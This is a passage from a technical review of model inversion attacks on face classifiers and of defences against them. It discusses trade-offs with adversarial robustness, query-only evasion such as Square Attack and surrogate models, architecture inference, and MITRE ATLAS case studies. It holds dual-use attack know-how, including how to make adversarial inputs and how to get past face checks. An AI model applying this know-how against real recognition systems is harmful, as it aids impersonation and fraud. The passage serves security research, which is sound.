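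There are also exceptions among the three defences. On a second collection of 1,000 celebrities, a network defended with MID leaked less than an undefended one but was more robust at a budget of 0.0025. The researchers acknowledge that the fit is a correlation. Each defence changes many things about a network, and any of those changes could affect both leakage and robustness.

### Anti Adversarial Training

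To test cause and effect, Torp and colleagues deliberately pushed networks towards non-robust features. Their method, Anti Adversarial Training, minimises

L(x, y) + λ min L(x + δ, y′), with the inner minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the usual loss, x is a photograph of person y, and y′ is another person chosen at random. For a photograph of Anna, the program finds a tiny change δ that moves the network's current answer towards Ben. It then trains the network to call the original photograph Anna and the altered one Ben. The two pictures look identical to a person, so the network can separate them only by the pattern in δ. Ordinary adversarial training would have taught it to call both pictures Anna. For ResNet-152, ε was 0.00015.

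The researchers trained ten networks and randomly assigned five to receive the extra term. Inversion succeeded 84% of the time against the ordinary networks and 6.5% against the others. Because nothing else differed systematically, the extra term caused the drop, but the experiment alone doesn't show how. The term may have removed visible features from the network, as intended, or it may have left them in place and made this attack's search fail.

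This training made networks far less robust. The paper's main network trained this way was 93.9% accurate on unaltered photographs, but only 11.9% accurate after changes of 0.00001, about a four-hundredth of a brightness step. An undefended network was still 96.0% accurate after changes of the same size.

The protection also varied between set-ups. On the 1,000-celebrity collection, Qiu and colleagues' attack succeeded 18.8% of the time against ResNet-152 and 38.9% against DenseNet-169. When *Confidently Wrong* trained its own versions, one leaked 56.4%, compared with 65.1% for the undefended network. So the method strongly affects leakage in some networks but is not a dependable defence.

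### Adapting the attack to the defence

Low leakage can also mean that the attack was badly suited to the defence. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, the same three researchers tested 13 training conditions: nine defences, no defence, two strengths of adversarial training, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two photographs with their labels blended to match. They kept the networks and the generator fixed and changed only the search, making its steps ten times larger and replacing the hyperbolic loss of Struppek and colleagues with one of two simpler losses.

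One of these losses uses negative label smoothing to attack networks defended with the same technique. It sets the target at about 1.05 instead of the 1 used in the usual cross-entropy loss, which changes the size of the gradient on the target's logit from 1 − p to about 1.05 − p, where p is the network's confidence in the target. This never falls below about 0.05, so the search still has a direction to follow when the network is overconfident.

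The table shows attack accuracy for ResNet-152 on the 530 celebrities. The middle column gives the highest accuracy among the standard attack and its two variants. The last column gives the standard attack's accuracy when its images are scored with a hardened evaluation classifier.

| Training | Standard attack | Best of three attacks | Standard attack, hardened evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
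| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 49.4% |
| MID | 39.1% | 59.0% | 21.9% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 63.1% | 47.0% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 90.6% | 33.1% |
| Anti Adversarial Training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Strong adversarial training | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

Negative label smoothing hid the faces from one particular search without removing them from the network. Even under the standard attack, the network's gradients visibly traced eyes, nose and mouth. The original evaluation of the defence included attacks with larger steps and attacks with cross-entropy, but none with both. Combining the two increases leakage, but not by much on every dataset. On the 1,000-celebrity collection, leakage with the defence rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

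Anti Adversarial Training was the only condition that the new attacks barely affected, and leakage on the larger collection rose only from 4.9% to 5.5%. This makes it more likely that the training actually removes visible features, although the new attacks are only two variants of one attack and a better search might still find some.

### How the evaluator changes the ranking

Mejia and colleagues found hardened networks easier to invert, but the table's first column suggests they are harder to invert. Scoring the same images with the hardened evaluator reverses that ranking, which is consistent with the finding by Mejia and colleagues.

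Smith and colleagues attribute this to the features each evaluator uses. An ordinary classifier relies partly on faint patterns, while a hardened one relies more on visible facial structure. Reconstructions from an ordinary network can contain the faint patterns, but those from a hardened network mostly lack them. The researchers therefore argue that the standard measure understates leakage from hardened networks.

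The hardened evaluator could be biased too, since it shares a training method with the hardened targets. Ho and colleagues showed that evaluators readily share a target network's errors. MaxViT, an evaluator of a different design trained on the same people, assigned 74% of one attack's false reconstructions to the target person, compared with 0.2% of strangers' photographs. A FaceNet-based distance measure places the reconstructions from the undefended and strongly hardened networks about equally far from the real photographs (0.81 and 0.85). Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. Human judgements of the same images would be the obvious way to decide between them.

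The choice also affects whether the link between leakage and robustness holds more widely. Smith and colleagues tried to predict leakage for 32 networks outside the groups used for fitting, including networks that used negative label smoothing, Trap-MID, RoLSS, MixUp and adversarial training.

| Formula and test | R-squared on the 32 networks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients published earlier, standard test | 0.317 | 34 points |
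| Refitted, standard test | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Refitted, adapted attacks | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Refitted, hardened evaluator | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Refitted, both changes | 0.740 | 16 points |

Refitting the formula on a new set of 16 networks accounts for more than half of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740, so better tests can't explain all of it. Eight of the 32 networks had also undergone adversarial training, and the hardened evaluator raises the measured leakage of exactly those networks, bringing it closer to the prediction. The relationship probably extends beyond the original three defences, but an error of 16 points is too large for robustness to replace an inversion test. Both papers come from the same group, share many trained networks and cover almost only face classifiers attacked with full access to their parameters.

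### False certainty

The reason a search fails matters to a defender because an attacker can often fix the search. *Confidently Wrong* measured networks' average confidence in their answers for people absent from their training data. It was 0.42 for an undefended network, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE (which erases random parts of the training photographs), and 0.90 with negative label smoothing.

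Inversion starts from randomly generated faces, which don't belong to anyone in the network's training data. If the network already assigns one of them to the target with near certainty, the search has nothing left to improve and stops at the wrong face. Across eight settings of each defence, higher confidence on faces of people outside the training data correlated with lower attack accuracy, with coefficients between −0.91 and −0.96.

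The paper also changed confidence directly with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before softmax. This changes the confidence but not the winning class. In the brightness example from the first section, logits of 6 and 4 give 88% confidence, and T = 4 lowers that to 62%. For a defended network, raising T from 4 to 35 reduced its average confidence in strangers from 0.90 to 0.37, and attack accuracy rose from 29% (24% elsewhere in the paper) to 84%. Sharpening an undefended network's scores reduced attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

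This is causal evidence that overconfidence hinders the attack, but perhaps not in the way the paper proposes. The hyperbolic loss first rescales the logits to a fixed total size, which cancels any division by the temperature T. If the experiment used this loss, as the paper indicates, temperature could only have changed which starting faces and final images the attack selected, not the gradient steps. Either way, an attacker who has the parameters can apply the same scaling, so overconfidence offers little lasting protection.

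*Confidently Wrong* recommends MixUp instead, which reduced attack accuracy from 85.9% to 10.9% without making the network more confident about strangers. But the paper tested only standard attacks, and Smith and colleagues' modified attacks had raised leakage under MixUp from 48.8% to 90.6%. Smith and colleagues used a version of MixUp that blended the photographs less evenly, so the stronger setting in *Confidently Wrong* might resist those attacks better.

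MixUp also reduces robustness more than the paper's summary suggests. At a budget of 0.0005, MixUp lowered accuracy under attack only from 84.7% to 75.6%. At 0.0025, accuracy with MixUp fell to zero in every set-up, including one where the undefended network kept 26%. The paper leaves that budget out when it calculates the loss of robustness because the undefended networks' scores were already low.

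### Rounding inside the network

Quantisation can also block a search without removing what the network has learned. It stores a network's weights and activations with fewer digits, usually to save memory. With a step size of 0.1, for example, activations of 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so the gradient is often zero, as it is when a service rounds its confidence scores.

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, found no usable gradient when they ran a white-box attack on palmprint classifiers quantised to 8 bits. Attacks that use only a model's answers to queries don't need a gradient, so they used such attacks to test whether quantisation also removes information. In one test, quantising a palmprint network to 4 bits reduced the attack's success rate from 54% to 26% and the network's recognition accuracy from 99.0% to 96.6%. An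 attack counted as successful only if both the target and an independent classifier recognised the intended person.

That network combined coarse rounding with an adjustment that keeps different people's features from spreading too far apart, so rounding may not explain the whole result. The evaluation Liu and Zhu describe covers recognition and reconstruction but not adversarial inputs. Bringing classes closer together could plausibly make it easier to push an input from one class to another, which would repeat the trade-off seen in the face classifiers.

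### What the attacker gains

Lost robustness changes little for an attacker who has the parameters and a realistic perturbation budget, because undefended networks already fail at 8/255. It matters more for an attacker who can only send queries. Such an attacker can still use one of AutoAttack's four methods, which tries random square changes and needs no gradients. Under this attack, with a budget of 0.0025, the undefended ResNet-152 tested by Torp and colleagues still classified 89.4% of photographs correctly. The figure was 33.4% with TL-DMI, 10.1% with Anti Adversarial Training and 9.6% with Trap-MID. These defences make it harder to learn what the enrolled people look like, but much easier to get one of them misidentified.

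MID's network is the exception, keeping 94.2% accuracy against the query-only attack at that budget and 88.8% even at 8/255, where the other defended networks fell below 4%. Randomness in its answers might explain this, since the attack searches by comparing scores, which can't separate a real improvement from noise. The results on the larger collection fit that explanation. At the smallest budget, each of the four attacks left 72% to 73% of photographs correctly classified, but only 57% were classified correctly under all four, as expected if different photographs failed by chance each time. If so, AutoAttack also understates MID's robustness, and MID's privacy may depend less on fragile features than the fitted formula implies.

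If a defence makes a network overconfident, an attacker may not need to perturb the input. A face recognition system has to reject people who aren't enrolled, often by requiring a minimum confidence. *Confidently Wrong* set the minimum so that 95% of enrolled people's photographs passed. At that setting, the undefended network accepted 19% of strangers' photographs, and the network defended with negative label smoothing accepted 98%. An attacker who only needs to pass as some enrolled person could therefore get past the defended network with an ordinary photograph of almost anyone, but couldn't choose which identity the system assigns.

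## How much inversion adds to an attack

An attacker who can get past a system with an ordinary photograph doesn't need inversion, and most other attackers have easier options too. With the model's parameters and a few sample images, an attacker can use the gradient to compute a perturbation directly, whereas inversion produces a picture of a class, which the attacker may still have to turn into an attack.

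### Attacks through queries

An attacker without the model's parameters can search at random. *Square Attack* (2019) describes a query-only method that later became part of AutoAttack. The method starts by adding faint vertical stripes to a picture. At each step, it picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour inside it up or down as far as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the model's scores move towards an error. The attacker needs confidence scores and the picture to be altered, but no other images.

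The paper tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with changes of up to 0.05 per colour value (about 13/255), counting any wrong label as a success. On ResNet-50, the attack never failed and took 73 queries on average. On Inception-v3, it took 197 queries on average and failed 0.3% of the time. On a version of VGG-16, the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks, each of which took a single query.

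Squares work well because convolutional networks scan a picture with small square filters. If a filter covers 3 by 3 pixels and the attacker changes 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete filter positions, a 3-by-12 strip contains 10, and scattered pixels may contain none. On ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels took 339 queries on average, compared with 73 for squares. General knowledge about a type of network can therefore eliminate most of the queries before the attacker learns anything about the particular model. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) found that the square-based attack failed least often and used the fewest queries of the four it compared.

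The random search starts again for every picture, whereas a surrogate needs training only once. Papernot and colleagues used Amazon's and Google's online services to train digit classifiers, then attacked the classifiers using only the labels they returned. Starting from 100 sample digits, they trained simple surrogates with 800 queries to each service, and needed no further queries however many digits they altered. Adversarial digits built on the surrogates fooled Amazon's model 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%. The changes were large, up to 0.3 per pixel, but people could still read the digits.

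An attacker who knows what the classes look like can make the sample data by hand instead of taking it from a dataset. To attack a third service, MetaMind, the researchers drew 100 digits with a laptop trackpad. The resulting surrogate recognised only 67% of real test digits, but its adversarial inputs fooled the service 78.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% when the researchers started from 150 digits from a dataset. More complex images need more data and queries. For a traffic sign classifier, the researchers started from 500 or 1,000 photographs and doubled the set six times, which implies 32,000 to 64,000 queries, and the attack succeeded 64% to 69% of the time.

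The table compares these query counts with those of early query-based inversion attacks. The MI-Face figure is the 20,608 queries needed to estimate one gradient multiplied by the average number of steps, 5.6.

| Method | What the attacker needs | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random squares, ResNet-50 | Confidence scores | 73 per photograph | Wrong label on every photograph |
| Surrogate, Amazon's digit classifier | Labels and 100 digits | 800 in total | Wrong label on 96.2% of digits |
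| Eigenface search (2003) | Match scores and photographs of other people | About 40,000 per face | A face that the recogniser may accept |
| MI-Face, simplest face recogniser | Confidence scores | About 115,000 per face | A likeness of the person |
| MI-Face on a copy of that recogniser | Confidence scores | 41,216 in total | Likenesses of all 40 people |

These tests used different models and had different goals, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable. One MI-Face reconstruction takes about as many queries as altering 1,600 photographs at 73 queries each. Newer inversion attacks need far fewer queries than older ones, but ordinary attacks also need fewer than they used to, and recent ones typically need under 1,000, according to NIST's 2025 taxonomy. The comparison also favours random search because it counts any wrong label as a success. Impersonating a particular person is harder,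 and a likeness of that person could help more.

### Inferring a hidden architecture

Knowledge about a model could still make an ordinary attack more effective. Oh et al. (2017) measured this for one kind of knowledge, the network's design, in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*. They trained a "metamodel", a classifier that takes another classifier's answers to a fixed set of pictures and predicts how that other classifier was built.

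To obtain training examples for the metamodel, the researchers trained 10,000 small digit classifiers, varying 12 properties such as the number of layers, the training method and the amount of training data. They discarded the inaccurate ones and added combinations of the rest. From the confidence scores for 100 digits, the metamodel predicted the properties of unfamiliar classifiers correctly 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% by chance. When they also optimised the query images, accuracy rose to 80.1%.

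In one version, the researchers optimised a single image so that classifiers with max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small patch, would label it a 1 and those without would label it a 0. The label revealed whether a classifier used max pooling 94.8% of the time. The search resembles class inversion, but it adjusts the image against thousands of the attacker's own models instead of the target.

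How much an attacker can learn depends on what the service returns. A full ranking of the ten digits, without scores, gave 69.7% accuracy. The least likely label alone gave 54.4%, and the top label alone gave only 39.5%. Accurate classifiers mostly give the same correct top label, so they differ mainly in how they rank the unlikely ones.

Oh and colleagues then tested whether such knowledge improves an attack, using 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five design families. With 100 queries, the metamodel identified the family of a hidden classifier 90.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. They compared perturbations built on other members of the predicted family with perturbations built on a mixture of families.

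The mixed perturbations caused 82.2% of images to be misclassified. Using the predicted family raised this to 85.7%, and using the true family raised it to 86.2%. Full access to the target gave 100%. Knowing the family closed about a fifth of the gap between a general attack and a white-box one. These figures are averages, and the percentage of images misclassified varied widely between families, as shown here.

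| Target's family | Unaltered images | Built on all families | Built on the same family |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 38% | 70% | 64% |
| VGG | 32% | 93% | 96% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 28% | 93% | 95% |
| ResNet | 30% | 75% | 87% |
| DenseNet | 29% | 80% | 90% |

Almost all of the gain comes from ResNet and DenseNet. For SqueezeNet, knowing the family made the attack worse. That family had only two members, so the attacker had a single surrogate. A varied set of surrogates was more useful than one from the same family. The test also used only 100 photographs.

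In one comparison by Papernot and colleagues, the success rate ranged from 43% to 76% across surrogate architectures, and the best surrogate was the one with the same design as the target. This suggests that architecture matters more than they acknowledged when they concluded that its effect is limited.

Oh and colleagues trained the attacker's models on the same image datasets as the target. *DREAM* (2024) points out that attackers can rarely get the target's training data, and proposes a version of the method that needs only the list of classes.

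An attacker who knows the target's architecture uses it only to choose a surrogate, and the perturbation still comes from the surrogate's gradients. Knowledge of the target's features would have to change the perturbation itself. The closest measurement is the transfer attack that used probes, which far outperformed a weak baseline with the same number of queries. This suggests that knowing features can help more than knowing which architecture the target uses, but the attacker had probed the surrogate and learned nothing directly about the target.

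A fair test of inversion would copy the design of Oh and colleagues. It would compare the success rates of four versions of the same attack, built with no knowledge of the target, with what inversion recovers, with the real data, and with full access. The experiments with class impressions come close but lack the no-knowledge version.

### What MITRE's catalogue records

Laboratory tests don't show what attackers choose to do. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue links each technique to case studies, some of which are real incidents and some researchers' exercises. The July 2026 version lists "Invert AI Model" under Exfiltration, its heading for the theft of data and models. The entry describes reconstructing training data from confidence scores, and the only harm it mentions is loss of privacy. *Invert AI Model*, a page in MITRE's catalogue of defences, repeats this definition.

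The catalogue rates the technique "Feasible" and model extraction "Realized". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting.

The catalogue lists inversion only under Exfiltration, although a technique can appear under several headings, as "Evade AI Model" does. Inversion would also fit under Reconnaissance, or under AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training surrogates and making adversarial inputs. Even Exfiltration, by its own description, can include stealing data "for use in staging future operations". By contrast, the catalogue classifies working out a model's family, as Oh and colleagues did, as a way of learning about the target. A defender who relies on the catalogue could therefore see inversion as a matter for the privacy team alone.

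None of the first 47 case studies in the file uses inversion, so none shows the full chain from a reconstruction to an adversarial input. Several show attackers or researchers getting the same kind of information in other ways:

- Researchers studying Cylance's malware detector turned on detailed logging, which exposed how the model scored files. They worked out which attributes counted in a file's favour and added attributes of harmless files to malware.
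- Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers. Researchers used them to train a copy, searched the copy for influential words and wrote emails that the real filter scored favourably.
- A team testing a commercial face identification service obtained the list of identities through queries, trained a surrogate on public data and printed a patch that caused chosen misidentifications.
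- Fraudsters who fooled the face check of a tax system bought photographs of their victims on an online black market and animated them with software.

The Proofpoint case comes closest to inversion, because the researchers searched a model for inputs with high scores and used what they found to write new ones. The Cylance case shows how valuable knowledge of features can be, but that knowledge came from the product's own logs.

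Real attackers may not need even that much. In 2022, logs from a commercial phishing detector showed that criminals had altered company logos by hand, such as by blurring, cropping or stretching them. The altered pages got past the component that compares logos, but other parts of the system caught them. MITRE cites a paper about the case, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*.

The chain's absence from the case studies is only weak evidence that nobody has used it. Many of the studies are exercises whose authors chose to publish them, and victims can't report what they don't notice. Someone who inverts a stolen model on their own computer leaves no trace in the victim's logs, and the resulting adversarial input doesn't reveal how the attacker prepared it.

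Inversion is also likely to be of little use for practical reasons. In the 2017 kill chain for attacks on machine learning, Nguyen calls it a theoretical possibility that inversion could tell an attacker about a security model's training data. Security teams adjust such models often, so an exact copy and any reconstruction made from it may be out of date a week later.

### When inversion should help most

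Inversion helps most when the attacker lacks something that the alternatives require. An example is NIST's gray-box case, in which the attacker has the model's parameters but no sample data. Class impressions were designed for this situation, but newer universal perturbations do as well or better without them. The trackpad digits also show that lacking a dataset is often a small obstacle, and it becomes a serious one only when the attacker can't draw, photograph or download anything resembling the model's inputs.

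If an attacker can only query the model, a lack of data may rule out inversion as well as surrogate training. The more effective query-only inversion methods train a decoder or a generator on public images similar to the private ones. An attacker who has such images could often train a surrogate on them instead, in which case inversion helps only if the images lack information the attacker needs.

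When the target class or person is secret, an attacker can train a generator on public photographs to produce realistic faces, but those photographs don't show the target's face. But an attacker who only has to fool the model can perturb someone else's photograph until the model scores it as the target. A likeness becomes necessary when the input must also convince a guard or a separate recogniser. Even then, a photograph from social media would usually be a better starting point than a reconstruction.

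Inversion may also be relatively more useful against a hardened model. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial inputs with changes of up to 0.3, their surrogate attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time under the same limit. Hardening tends to make reconstructions clearer, so an attacker who can submit any image could have more success with a reconstructed face than with a faint perturbation. None of these experiments tested both approaches on the same hardened model.

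Inversion is most useful when the attacker has a stolen embedding but neither a photograph nor a class score to work from. A decoder like the one tested on FaceNet needs a copy of the encoder for training, but no queries to the system under attack. If that copy includes the parameters, the attacker can instead use the gradient to alter any photograph until its embedding matches the stolen one. Inversion has the clearest advantage when the attacker can only query the encoder and has many embeddings to match, because the decoder only has to be trained once.
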